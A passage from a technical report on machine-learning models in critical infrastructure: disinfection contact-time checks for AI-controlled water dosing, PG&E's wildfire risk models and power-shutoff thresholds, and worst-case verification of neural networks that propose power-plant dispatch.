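$$CT = C \times T, \qquad T = b\,\frac{V}{Q}$$

Here $V$ is the volume of water in the tank, $Q$ is the flow and $b$ is the baffling factor, which allows for water that takes a short cut through the tank. In a worksheet from the New Mexico Environment Department (2017), for example, an 80,000-gallon tank with a flow of 1,000 gallons a minute holds the water for 80 minutes on average. A baffling factor of 0.6 reduces the time counted toward disinfection to 48 minutes.

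Suppose another tank has an effective contact time of 60 minutes and a chlorine concentration of 0.8 mg/L. Its $CT$ is 0.8 × 60 = 48 mg·min/L. Tables from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) give the value needed against *Giardia*, a parasite that resists chlorine fairly well. The requirement depends on temperature, pH and how much of the work the filters do. A plant without filters must inactivate 99.9% of the parasites, which engineers call 3-log. A plant with suitable filters may need only 0.5-log from chlorine, or about 68%, and so one-sixth of the $CT$. At pH 8.0 and 0.8 mg/L, the tables give these values:

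| Water temperature | $CT$ needed for 3-log | $CT$ needed for 0.5-log | Is 48 enough for 0.5-log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 158 | 26 | Yes |
| 5 °C | 210 | 35 | Yes |
| 0.5 °C | 295 | 49 | No |

A chlorine concentration of 0.8 mg/L is ample in autumn but slightly too low in the coldest water. A feedback controller could hold exactly that concentration all winter, and the chlorine readings would not reveal the shortfall. Raising the concentration to 0.9 mg/L would give a $CT$ of 54, against a requirement of about 50. This example applies US rules and does not assess Hwaseong, which also treats its water with ozone.

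Checking against a legal minimum concentration would not reveal the problem either. The Ohio Administrative Code (2020) requires at least 0.2 mg/L of free chlorine in water entering the pipes, and the concentration in the example is four times above that. Ohio therefore also requires a minimum level of inactivation.

A small pH error can also change the result. Dividing the 3-log table values in the Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* by six gives a requirement of 41 at 0.5 °C and pH 7.5, so 48 would pass. If the true pH is 8.0 but the meter reads 7.8, interpolating between the table values gives a requirement of 46, and the software approves water that fails the requirement at pH 8.0.

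The result also depends on how the software reads the tables. *Appendix B Percent Inactivation of G. Lamblia Cysts*, the text of a state rule, allows interpolation between temperatures, but a plant that does not interpolate must use the value for the lower temperature. At 4.9 °C, interpolation gives a requirement of about 35. Without it, the plant must use the 0.5 °C value of 49, so cooling from 5 °C to 4.9 °C turns a pass into a fail. The stricter method is safer and simpler to program, but it uses more chlorine, which forms more by-products.

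Saving electricity can also weaken disinfection. Hwaseong's AI schedules pumps and predicts the level of the treated-water tank. In the example, if a new schedule raised the flow by 25% and lowered the water level by 10%, the contact time would fall from 60 to about 43 minutes. With no change in the chlorine, the $CT$ would be 34.6, just below the requirement of 35 at 5 °C. The software therefore has to repeat the check for every proposed pump schedule. K-water is familiar with the connection, since Hyung's master's thesis included disinfection in the choice of pump schedule. EPA's *Disinfection Profiling and Benchmarking* (1999) bases the calculation on the peak hourly flow, because a daily average could miss an hour with too little contact time.

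### Storms, seasons and dirty sensors

Model drift is the loss of accuracy as the process or its data move away from the training conditions. In water treatment, a single year of training data may be unrepresentative. At the plant Hyung studied, the incoming turbidity exceeded 6.6 NTU on 124 days in 2014 but only 21 in 2015. K-water trains its models on one to three years of data, so the training data might include very few severe storms. Rain is an imperfect warning of high turbidity, since only 127 of the 358 days above 6.6 NTU in four years had rain on the same day.

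The simplest way to detect drift is to compare new inputs with the training data. A program that sorts water into ten classes will put even very unusual water into one of them unless engineers add a "none" class. They could use that class whenever the readings are too far from all ten, and have an operator make the decision instead. As with the cooling fallback, the handover has to leave enough time to recover, but here a new dose may take hours to show its effect.

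Another method is to add up small errors in the result. Suppose the plant measures the turbidity after settling, $x_t$, once an hour and calculates

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.55\right)$$

The value 0.55 is the 0.5 NTU target plus an allowance for ordinary variation. The software raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches 0.3. If turbidity stays at 0.6 NTU, $S_t$ grows by 0.05 an hour and the alarm comes after six hours. At 0.8 NTU it comes after two hours. An alarm set at 1 NTU would miss both cases. The settling time adds to this delay, so the method suits a slow seasonal change better than a storm.

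Many operators will want to retrain a model that has drifted. *Device and Method for Selecting Optimal Water Treatment Model* (2023), a patent application, proposes testing the existing model against new ones on evaluation data and keeping the best. But after three years of automatic dosing, the doses in a plant's recent records are largely the AI's own. If the evaluation treats these as correct, a new model that repeats the old model's mistakes would score well. Jar tests or measured water quality would be a better standard.

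The hardest case is a sensor that fails without looking faulty. Suppose dirt on the turbidity meter makes storm water at 60 NTU read 20. The model then sets a dose that suits 20 NTU. A drift detector that uses the same meter detects nothing unusual, because the reading is ordinary and the dose matches it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats both the control and its check. The separate meter after the basins would show the problem about three hours later in the earlier example.

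A detector needs measurements that the fault does not affect. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) uses equipment in the data network to check a process model against live data from a small laboratory plant. In the plant's linked tanks, water levels, valve positions and pump activity affect one another, so a false reading can contradict the others. This evidence concerns water levels, however, and there are fewer such simple relationships for checking a chemical dose.

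Hwaseong already has access to readings from other sites that could help check its own. According to the University of Seoul slides, the team had turbidity, temperature and conductivity readings from the Paldang intake and the Suji plant but left them out of the model because they were similar to Hwaseong's. That similarity makes them useful for checking Hwaseong's readings, even though they add little to the model. If Paldang reports 60 NTU and Hwaseong still reads 20 after the water has had time to arrive, someone should look at the meter before trusting the dose.

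## Wildfire models and power shutoffs in California

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern and central California, uses machine learning to help decide when to turn off its customers' power. In dry, windy weather, a branch that hits a live line can start a fire large enough to destroy a town. PG&E therefore sometimes turns lines off before the wind arrives, which it calls a Public Safety Power Shutoff. The models help select the lines, but a company officer decides whether to turn them off, unlike at Hwaseong, where the dosing software operates the equipment.

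Either mistake can do serious harm. In November 2018, PG&E warned customers of a possible shutoff because the forecast showed gusts of up to 45 mph (72 km/h). Claims Journal (2018) reports that the weather never quite met the company's criteria, so the power stayed on. By the time the wind eased, a failed PG&E transmission line had started the Camp Fire, which killed more than 80 people. In October 2026, shutoffs cut power to many homes and businesses, as reported in CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns* (2026). Nobody can say for certain how many of the lines that were shut off would have started a fire.

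### From the forecast to a risk score

PG&E's *Predicting Risk, Preventing Impact* (2026), a set of slides from its meteorologists, describes the models. A weather model forecasts wind, temperature and moisture hour by hour for the next 129 hours, and machine learning refines the result to cells of 0.7 square kilometres. For each cell and hour, three further models then supply the factors in this product:

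$$P(\text{catastrophic fire}) = P(\text{outage}) \times P(\text{ignition} \mid \text{outage}) \times P(\text{catastrophic} \mid \text{ignition})$$

The outage model was trained on about 650,000 outages since 2008. Its inputs include wind, the height of nearby trees and the age of the poles. The ignition model was trained on data showing which outages since 2015 started a fire. The third factor, which PG&E calls the Fire Potential Index, depends on weather, terrain and how dry the vegetation is.

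The product matters because the weather that breaks the most lines is not always the most dangerous. Suppose that in a winter storm a cell has a 1 in 200 chance of an outage in a given hour, 1 in 1,000 outages starts a fire, and 1 in 1,000 fires becomes catastrophic. In a dry autumn wind, the chance of an outage might be only 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 50 outages starts a fire and 1 in 5 fires becomes catastrophic. The autumn wind is then a fifth as likely to cause an outage but 800 times as likely to cause a catastrophic fire.

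### The thresholds in 2026

PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) gives the current numbers, which apply to distribution lines, the local lines that serve homes. The company filed the report on 30 July about a shutoff on 15 July.

| Measure | Threshold | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained wind | Above 19 mph (31 km/h) | Required |
| Relative humidity | Below 30% | Required |
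| Moisture in dead twigs | Below 9% | Required |
| Moisture in thicker dead branches | Below 12% | Required |
| Satellite measure of how green the vegetation is | Below 0.36 | Required |
| Fire Potential Index | Above 0.20 | Required |
| Combined score | Above 6 | One route to a shutoff |
| Simulated fire | Spreads faster than 0.6 km/h, with flames over 3 metres | Another route |
| Affected area | More than 140 cells, or about 98 square kilometres | Minimum size of an event |

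Urgent unrepaired faults and dangerous trees count as a third route and also raise the combined score. The score is hard for an outsider to interpret because the report does not give its scale. A product of probabilities cannot exceed 1, so PG&E must have rescaled it.

The company Technosylva runs the fire simulations, more than 100 million a day. This route can lead to a shutoff even if the models predict a low chance of an outage, so it covers causes that are hard to predict, such as animals and drifting metallic balloons. It gives some protection against errors in the outage model, but none against a wrong wind forecast, which affects both the outage model and the fire simulations.

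PG&E's *Wildfire Safety Power Outages 2023 Decision-Making Guide* (2023) set the same limits for wind and humidity but required a Fire Potential Index above 0.7. PG&E revised the model in 2024, and the new threshold of 0.20 applies to the new model's probabilities, so the drop does not show that PG&E has become more willing to cut power. The minimum area barely changed, from 25 cells of 4 square kilometres to 140 of the smaller cells. A threshold therefore needs to be recorded with its model version, or a model update can change the policy without anyone changing the number.

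### Field observations and the officer's decision

From 12 hours before the planned shutoff, the meteorologists rely less on forecasts and more on weather stations, cameras, satellites and field observers. The lead meteorologist summarises the evidence for the Officer-in-Charge, who decides whether to cut power. PG&E created the Officer-in-Charge role to make senior management accountable and allow fast decisions, according to its emergency procedure, the *Public Safety Power Shutoff Annex to the CERP*.

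It is not entirely clear how far the thresholds bind that officer. PG&E's flowchart says the company turns off power if any of the three routes applies, but the accompanying text says only that it "may need to", and adds that no single threshold requires a shutoff.

The July event shows how little time the officer may have. PG&E's meteorologists noticed the risk on 13 July, when forecasts began to show an unusual combination of dry air and wind from the sea. The officer approved the shutoff at 12:30 on 15 July. By the time PG&E had settled on an area, it had missed the regulator's window for warning emergency services and other public-safety partners 48 to 72 hours ahead. An earlier decision would have given people more time to prepare but would have relied on a less certain forecast.

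Outside forecasters also differed somewhat. One National Weather Service office issued a red flag warning, the agency's alert for critical fire weather, while two others mentioned elevated risk but decided against a warning. A federal fire-forecasting centre rated the danger as high in parts of the area. PG&E could reasonably count these forecasts as support, but not as independent confirmation for every power line.

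### When a shutoff is worth its cost

The simplest rule for such a decision compares the cost of acting, $C$, with the loss from a fire, $L$. Assume that a shutoff always prevents the loss. Turning off the lines then costs $C$ whatever happens. Leaving them on costs $L$ with probability $p$, or $pL$ on average. PG&E should act if

$$pL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a shutoff costs $2 million and a fire would cost $1 billion, a shutoff is justified once the probability of a fire reaches 0.2%, or 1 in 500. At that level, 499 of every 500 shutoffs will prove unnecessary, even though each was the right decision. A false alarm rate that would be far too high for replacing pump bearings can be acceptable here because the possible loss is far larger than the cost of a shutoff.

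Assuming that a shutoff prevents the whole loss overstates its benefit, because lightning or a car can still start a fire in the same wind. If a shutoff prevents 80% of the expected loss, the threshold rises to $C/(0.8L)$, or 0.25%.

A threshold for a whole event also implies very small probabilities for each cell. If 140 cells are dangerous for ten hours each, an event probability of 0.2% corresponds to an average of 1.4 in a million per cell per hour. The cells all use the same wind forecast, so they can share an error in these probabilities, and even a modest shared error can change the decision.

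### How a good ranking can give a bad decision

Suppose the true risk is 0.3% but the model gives 0.15%. The true expected loss is $3 million, so a shutoff costing $2 million is worthwhile. Using the model's estimate, PG&E calculates an expected loss of only $1.5 million and leaves the lines on. This mistake costs an extra $1 million on average.

Three fairly small errors can roughly halve a risk estimate. If each of the three factors multiplied together is 20% too low, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the true risk, so a true risk of 0.3% is estimated as 0.15%.

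A model is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. Among many days with a predicted risk of 0.15%, about 0.15% should have a fire. PG&E's slides instead report the outage model's AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with an outage than to one without. The AUROC is 0.72 averaged over the causes of outages and 0.84 for outages caused by vegetation. It measures only how well the model ranks cases, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged but could prevent a necessary shutoff.

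Calibration is much harder to test for catastrophic fires than for outages. PG&E can check the outage model against hundreds of thousands of outages, but there is less evidence for each further factor, and the last one depends on a handful of disasters. If the predicted risk is 0.15% a day, the model predicts 1.5 fires over 1,000 such days. If the true risk is 0.3%, about 3 will occur, but 3 or more would also occur about 19% of the time if the model were correct. Over 6,000 such days, the difference between 9 predicted fires and about 18 actual fires would usually be clear, but few utilities can wait that long.

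PG&E's slides use "event calibration" to mean choosing the threshold, which differs from calibration in the sense used here. Choosing a threshold can work even if the score is not a true probability. For example, if the score is always half the real risk, halving the threshold corrects for the error. The error matters when someone compares the score with a cost, or when the error is larger in some kinds of weather than in others.

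### Replaying 31 years of weather

To choose its thresholds, PG&E calculated the score for 31 years of past weather. For each possible threshold, a calculation like this shows how often the company would have cut power, how many customers would have been affected, and which historical fires started where and when the power would have been off. With a lower threshold, the power would have been off for more of those fires, but the company would also have cut it more often.

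An earlier replay suggested that shutoffs would have been routine. In internal emails from December 2020, now in court records (PG&E, 2020), an employee had the impression that only one year in 30, 2016, would have passed without a shutoff under the 2019 criteria. The 2020 criteria dropped several of the weakest events. A colleague asked why the average number of events per year left out 2015 and 2016, since "zeros are part of the data too". If both were zero years in a 30-year record, leaving them out would overstate the average by 7%, a small error.

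The newer slides label eight fires on the replay: Camp, Atlas, Redwood Valley, Butte, Dixie, Cascade, Zogg and Sulphur. They do not show how many fires the current threshold would have missed. Four of the eight (Atlas, Redwood Valley, Cascade and Sulphur) started in the same windstorm in October 2017, so the eight fires cover only five separate periods of weather. Even if the threshold had caught all five, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate for future periods of this kind would be 45%.

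The replay also partly tests the models on familiar data, because all eight fires burned between 2015 and 2021 and the models learned from outages and ignitions in those years. A fairer test would train the models without one year's data, replay that year, and repeat this for each year with a major fire.

Recent weather has also differed from much of that history. PG&E (2026) describes a shutoff on 17 and 18 May as its first in that month. The July event came with wind from the sea, which does not usually lead to a shutoff, although PG&E (2025) reports another such case in June 2025. The 31 years may include similar weather, but few major fires with which to check whether the threshold suits it.

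### Evidence that a shutoff removes

A shutoff prevents PG&E from learning whether the line would have started a fire, so overestimates of risk are harder to detect than underestimates. If the model underestimates the risk, the lines stay on and a fire may reveal the mistake. If it estimates a 0.3% risk on days when the true risk is 0.1%, PG&E cuts the power, no fire starts, and the shutoff appears to have worked.

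The missing outcomes could also distort later versions of the model. PG&E trains the outage model on every hour since 2008, labeling each hour by whether an unplanned outage occurred. A shutoff is a planned outage. If shutoff hours stay in the data as hours without an unplanned outage, the model will learn that lines rarely fail in the most dangerous wind. PG&E gives more weight to recent years, which would strengthen the effect. The company can avoid this by removing the shutoff hours, but it then has less data on extreme weather. PG&E does not say in its descriptions of the model how it handles these hours.

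Patrols provide some of the missing evidence, because crews inspect the lines before turning them back on. The crews count damage, such as a fallen wire, and hazards, such as a branch that was hanging in the wires and could have caused a spark.

| Shutoff | Customers without power | Damage found | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 21,357 | 9 | 2 |
| May 2026 | 4,583 | 3 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 5,186 | 0 | 0 |

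The figures for 2024 come from an earlier PG&E report, and those for May from PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) of 2 June. With a threshold near 1 in 500, most correct shutoffs would not prevent a fire, so the zero in July, despite gusts of up to 55 mph (89 km/h) nearby, does not show that the shutoff was wrong. A broken line does not always ignite the grass below it, so the nine cases of damage in 2024 do not mean that nine fires were prevented.

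PG&E could use the patrols to test the outage model more directly. If the model repeatedly predicted ten failures during a shutoff and crews found only one or two, its probabilities would probably be too high. The comparison is biased, though, because patrols can miss a branch that blew against a wire and fell away without leaving damage. It also tests only the first of the three factors.

The report on the May shutoff includes simulations of fires that might have spread from the four places with damage or hazards. Technosylva did a similar analysis of a shutoff in late October 2019 for the state regulator, starting simulated fires where crews had found damage. It called the results a glimpse of "what may have been" and warned that a full assessment would need more analysis. These simulations assume that a fire starts, so they can estimate how bad it would have been but not whether it would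 have started. Technosylva's models now also help PG&E choose which lines to turn off. If the models used before and after a shutoff share an error in how they simulate fire spread, that error could support the decision and then make it look correct.

### Harm to people without power

Losing power can be dangerous for people who depend on ventilators, oxygen concentrators or electric wheelchairs. The May shutoff affected 232 customers in Medical Baseline, a programme that includes people with electrical medical equipment, and the July shutoff affected 151, about 5% and 3% of those without power. In July, the power went off on the 15th and PG&E did not declare any area safe until 06:47 the next morning, so a battery that runs an oxygen concentrator for four hours would have run out before then. PG&E then needed another 3.6 hours on average to restore service.

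These counts understate the number of people at risk because PG&E counts each meter as one customer, however many people it serves, and the programme's total excludes anyone who never enrolled. Without receiving any notice, 16 customers lost power in July and 24 in May. The power cuts also reached 129 critical facilities in July and 220 in May.

PG&E reduces the harm from shutoffs with batteries, temporary generators and switches that isolate smaller parts of the grid. It estimates that these measures spared about 22,800 customers in July. One of them, a wheelchair user in Lockwood who kept large animals, told the company that it would not have been feasible to leave home. PG&E's *Your Guide to Public Safety Power Shutoffs* reports that shutoffs affected 1.9 million fewer customers in 2024 than in 2019, but attributes this partly to favourable weather.

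These numbers show who lost power but don't measure how many of them became ill or died as a result. Estimating that would require comparing hospital visits and deaths during shutoffs with those in similar areas that kept their power.

### The regulators' demands and PG&E's replies

After investigating the 2019 shutoffs, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) required utilities to quantify the risks of cutting power as well as those of leaving it on. PG&E responded with a tool that divides the benefit of avoiding a wildfire by the harm of the shutoff for each circuit. A ratio above one supports a shutoff. In July, the ratio was above one for all 24 distribution circuits and one of two transmission lines. The other transmission line had no customers or wildfire data and was included only because it was connected to a line at risk.

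The tool estimates wildfire deaths and destroyed buildings from Technosylva's simulations. It estimates deaths from a shutoff by multiplying the expected customer-minutes without power by a death rate from past outages, including PG&E's shutoffs, the 2003 blackout in New York City and Hurricanes Sandy and Irma. If that rate were 0.01 deaths per million customer-minutes, a 20-hour shutoff of 5,186 customers would count as about 0.06 deaths. But an average that includes New York may be inaccurate for a rural area, and deaths caused by an outage are difficult to separate from those caused by a hurricane.

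The tool gives extra weight to customers with medical needs. PG&E says this weight applies to the length of their outage, but in its formulas the weight multiplies only the reliability and financial harm, not the estimated deaths. If the formulas are complete, the tool assigns the same risk of death to each minute without power for a healthy customer as for one on a ventilator.

A larger problem may be that PG&E's list of inputs omits the probability of ignition. In the earlier example, a loss of $1 billion divided by a cost of $2 million gives a ratio of 500. If the chance of that loss is 0.1%, the expected ratio is 0.5 and the shutoff is not worthwhile. Unless the tool includes this probability elsewhere, a ratio above one shows only that a fire would be worse than a shutoff.

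The ratio is not binding. PG&E notes that the lead meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even when the tool rates the shutoff as riskier, because an eight-hour simulation can greatly understate a fire that burns for days. That reason is fair, but this discretion makes the tool better at supporting shutoffs than at preventing them.

A separate state agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety), reviews PG&E's *2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan*, which covers shutoffs and longer-term work such as burying lines. In 2025, Energy Safety found 12 critical issues in the plan, including targets with caveats about future changes and inadequate support for PG&E's choices about which lines to strengthen. PG&E (2025) replied on 9 September with changes that included removing caveats from its targets, and Energy Safety (2026) approved the plan on 5 February. The objections are indirectly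 relevant to shutoffs, because a stronger line can safely stay on in worse weather, but they do not establish whether 6 is the right score at which to turn a line off.

### Who bears which risk

Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, PG&E could not calculate the right threshold from data alone, because $C$ and $L$ fall on different people. Customers who lose power bear most of $C$, while much of $L$ falls on people in the path of a fire, who may live in another town. PG&E also bears part of $L$ because it can be liable for fires its equipment starts, and such liabilities drove it into bankruptcy in 2019.

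The threshold therefore depends on whose costs are included. Suppose a shutoff costs $2 million, of which PG&E pays $200,000 and its customers bear the rest. If the company counted only its own share but was liable for a fire's full $1 billion cost, it would cut power at a risk of 0.02% instead of 0.2%. PG&E's tool does include harm to customers, but the incentive to cut power at a lower risk is one reason for a regulator to check the threshold.

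How much weight to give a disaster is also a choice, and PG&E's tool deliberately gives extra weight to rare, severe events. If it counted the billion-dollar fire as twice as bad, the threshold would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, and more people would lose power to reduce the risk of the same fire. Residents of a forested town with one road out might welcome that change, while someone on a ventilator 30 kilometres away might not. Historical weather data can't settle that disagreement.

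PG&E could at least make the choice easier to examine by publishing how many shutoffs, affected medical customers and missed fires the replay produces at scores of 5, 6 and 7. In its July report, PG&E mentions studies of how the criteria change the number of shutoffs and affected customers, but does not give the results.

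## Neural networks that propose power-plant dispatch

A neural network's proposal for how much each power plant should generate is easier to check than PG&E's wildfire models, which can be tested against only a few catastrophic fires. Engineers can write the grid's limits as equations and compare any proposal with them. For a small neural network, they can also calculate the worst violation of those limits that any input within a given range could cause.

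### Meeting demand at the lowest cost

Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing each generator's output to minimize total cost while keeping supply equal to demand and every generator, line and voltage within its limits. These outputs are called the dispatch.

Suppose a city needs 100 MW. A distant plant can supply it at $20 per megawatt-hour, but only over a line that can carry at most 60 MW. A plant in the city charges $50. The cheapest dispatch is 60 MW from the distant plant and 40 MW from the local one, which costs $3,200 an hour.

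For a whole grid with generator outputs $p$ and demands $d$, the simplest version is

$$\min_p \; c^\top p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \textstyle\sum p = \sum d, \quad p^{\min} \le p \le p^{\max}, \quad |\Phi(p-d)| \le F$$

where $c$ holds the generators' costs, $F$ the line limits, and the matrix $\Phi$ converts the surplus or shortage at each point of the grid into flows on the lines. Engineers call this approximation DC optimal power flow, although the grid still carries alternating current. It ignores losses and treats every voltage as constant. The AC version uses the full equations and includes voltage limits, but it is much harder to solve.

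A neural network can learn from thousands of solved cases and then estimate the dispatch for a new set of demands in milliseconds. This speed is attractive when wind and solar power lead operators to study many possible futures at once. Ugwumadu, Tabarez and colleagues are sceptical of using machine learning for AC calculations, but they agree that conventional solvers can become impractical in real time when a large grid is in trouble.

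### Small errors at the limit

A network with low average error can still violate limits, because the cheapest dispatch usually lies exactly on some of them. In the example, the optimal dispatch puts the line at its 60 MW limit. A network that proposes 62 and 38 MW is wrong by only 2 MW but overloads the line. Its dispatch costs $3,140, less than the true optimum, so comparing costs would make the mistake look like an improvement.

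*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that proposes dispatches for a test grid with 300 buses (points where lines, generators and loads connect). The network's average error was 0.9% of the generators' ranges, and its dispatches were on average slightly cheaper than the optimum. However, the largest line overload in each test case averaged 96 MW.

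Small errors can also add up. In this design, the network sets every generator except one, the slack generator, which makes up the difference between supply and demand. If the network sets each of 18 generators 8 MW too low, the slack generator has to produce an extra 144 MW. The slack generator had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks that Venzke and colleagues trained.

### Turning a network into inequalities

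Testing more cases can reveal larger violations but cannot prove that no larger ones exist. Venzke and colleagues therefore wrote the trained network as a set of constraints and used an optimisation program to search for the demands that cause the worst violation.

Most of a neural network is linear arithmetic, which such a program can use directly. The exception is the ReLU unit, which turns its input $x$ into $y = \max(0, x)$. If $x$ always lies between a negative bound $l$ and a positive bound $u$, the following constraints describe the unit exactly:

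$$y \ge x, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le x - l(1-b), \qquad y \le u\,b, \qquad b \in \{0,1\}$$

The variable $b$ records whether the unit is on (1) or off (0). Take $l = -4$ and $u = 6$:

- $y \ge x$ keeps the output from falling below the input.
- $y \ge 0$ keeps the output from becoming negative.
- $y \le x - l(1-b)$ becomes $y \le x$ when the unit is on. Together with the first inequality, this forces $y = x$. When the unit is off, it becomes $y \le x + 4$, which excludes nothing because $y$ is then 0 and $x$ is at least −4.
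- $y \le ub$ becomes $y \le 0$ when the unit is off, which forces $y = 0$. When the unit is on, it becomes $y \le 6$, which $x$ never exceeds anyway.

The constraints rule out the wrong value of $b$. If $x = 3$ and $b = 0$, they would require $y$ to be at least 3 and at most 0. If $x = -2$ and $b = 1$, they would require $y$ to be at least 0 and at most −2.

The worst-case overload is then

$$v^* = \max_{d \in D} \; \max_{\ell} \; \max\left(0,\; |f_\ell(d)| - F_\ell\right)$$

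where $D$ is the permitted range of demands and $f_\ell(d)$ is the flow on line $\ell$ under the network's dispatch. Or's limit check searched the plausible states for one proposed action. This one covers every proposal the network could make within $D$.

A network with 150 ReLU units has $2^{150}$ possible on-off patterns, far too many to try. The program first lets each on-off variable $b$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound on the violation. It then splits the problem into cases with $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ and discards every case whose upper bound is below a violation it has already found. The largest violation found is the exact maximum once it equals the highest remaining upper bound.

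Tight bounds make this much faster. With $x = 1$, $l = -4$ and $u = 6$, a fractional $b$ lets $y$ reach 3 instead of its true value of 1. With looser bounds of $l = -40$ and $u = 60$, $y$ could reach 24.6. The ceiling would then be much too high, and the program could discard fewer cases.

### What 100,000 samples missed

Venzke and colleagues tested DC networks for seven benchmark grids with 9 to 300 buses. Each network had three layers of 50 ReLU units, and each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table compares the worst violations found across all 100,000 training and test samples with the calculated worst case, averaged over five networks per grid.

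| Grid | Generator limit: worst in samples | Generator limit: worst case | Line limit: worst in samples | Line limit: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 52 MW | 271 MW | 37 MW | 120 MW |
| 57 buses | 4 MW | 24 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 149 MW | 998 MW | 16 MW | 511 MW |
| 300 buses | 475 MW | 3,659 MW | 693 MW | 3,449 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was about 33 times the largest in the samples. On the 57-bus grid, the calculation found no line overload anywhere in the range. On a laptop, the calculation took an average of 3.4 minutes to tighten the bounds and 1.4 minutes to find both worst cases.

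The samples missed the worst cases because these lay at the edges of the range, with many loads near their minimum or maximum at once. If the 118-bus grid's 99 loads vary independently, fewer than one sample in $10^{69}$ has every load in the top or bottom tenth of its range. A possible remedy is to train the network on a wider range of loads than it will handle in use. For three of the grids, cutting 8 percentage points off each end of the permitted range reduced every worst-case measure to less than a fifth of its original value.

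Some of these worst cases may never occur, because real loads tend to rise and fall together. One district is unlikely to be at 60% of its maximum while every neighbour is at 100%. An operator could exclude such combinations by adding further linear limits on the demands, but would need good evidence that they are impossible.

The true worst case could be higher than the table shows, because the calculation used a shortcut. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed every ReLU unit that had stayed on, or stayed off, in all the samples, which was more than half of the units. But a unit that was off in 100,000 samples could still turn on for an untested input, and the calculation would miss that input. Fixing a unit is safe only if the bounds $l$ and $u$ show that it cannot switch.

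### Larger grids

Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, extended the method to DC networks for grids with up to 2,869 buses. To find inputs that caused large violations, they started from the 50 worst samples and repeatedly changed the demands in the direction that increased the violation. To lower the upper bound on the violation, they used α,β-CROWN, a program that encloses each ReLU unit between straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) attributes the program's speed to graphics processors, which can bound many parts of the input range in parallel.

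The table gives the largest gap between supply and demand as a share of maximum total demand. The solver had five hours for each grid.

| Grid | Worst in samples | Worst found by any method | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 buses | 6.2% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| 793 buses | 8.7% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| 1,354 buses | 24.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| 2,869 buses | 11.9% | 23.0% | 77.8% |

For the largest grid, the average gap was only 0.21%, but the worst-case gap is somewhere between 23% and 78%. A gap of at least 23% on a single input is enough to reject the network, and the quick search found nearly the worst known input in every grid. Only a low upper bound on the gap can justify accepting a network, and this takes much longer to compute. The calculation took 147 seconds for a grid with 1,354 buses but over two hours for one with 300, so size alone doesn't determine the time.

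### Voltages and alternating current

AC networks are harder to verify because power depends on products of voltages and currents. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs on grids with 57 to 793 buses. In the first, the neural network predicts generator settings, and a conventional power-flow program calculates the resulting voltages and line flows. In the second, the neural network predicts every voltage, and simple formulas give the remaining quantities. The first design was 40 to 140 times as fast as solving the full AC problem, and the second was 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast.

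The team could verify every limit only with the second design, because their method cannot carry bounds through the power-flow program. They also trained some networks with a penalty on the calculated worst case. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) had earlier reduced worst-case violations by including the grid's equations in training (*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*).

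These results are for the voltage-predicting network on the 793-bus grid. The violations are in "per unit", which for voltage means a fraction of the nominal value and for power usually means multiples of 100 MW.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With worst-case penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest generator power violation in 5,000 test cases | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Proven ceiling on that violation | 3,820 | 4.66 |
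| Largest voltage violation in the test cases | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Proven ceiling on that violation | 53 | 0.35 |
| Average share of active demand met at each load | 89.5% | 84.9% |

The violations in the test cases did not fall, even though the ceilings dropped enormously. A ceiling of 3,820 would mean 382,000 MW on a grid with a total load of 13,218 MW, so it mostly reflects how loose the original calculation was. The penalty made the network far easier to verify, which is useful, but this is not evidence that its ordinary dispatches became safer. Those dispatches matched demand at individual loads less well than before.

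The remaining ceiling on voltage violations is also too high to be reassuring, because it allows a voltage to be outside its limit by 35% of the nominal value. Giraud and colleagues accept that it may have to fall before the networks are widely used. They are less worried about generators because software can clip each generator's output to the permitted range. But if clipping removes 50 MW from one generator, another has to supply it, and that can overload a line. The best result was on the 57-bus grid, where the team proved that no permitted demand would lead to an overloaded line.

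Verification programs have improved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included 69 AC problems, with an average time limit of ten minutes each. α,β-CROWN settled 68, proving 62 properties and finding counterexamples to 6. These problems were narrower than those in the earlier research because they covered changes in demand around a known load profile rather than the full operating range. The researchers who proposed the problems also adjusted the permitted violations according to how easily a simple search could find a counterexample, so a proof does not mean that a grid operator would accept the result.

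### Three ways to avoid a bad dispatch

An operator who cannot prove that a neural network always respects the limits can add a safety margin during training. In the city example, engineers could train the network as if the line's limit were 57 MW. An error of up to 3 MW would then keep the line within its real limit. The margin would add $90 an hour, or 2.8%, to the cost. *DeepOPF+* (2020) used this approach for DC networks and reported that every test dispatch on grids with 30 to 300 buses met all the limits, with only a small increase in cost.

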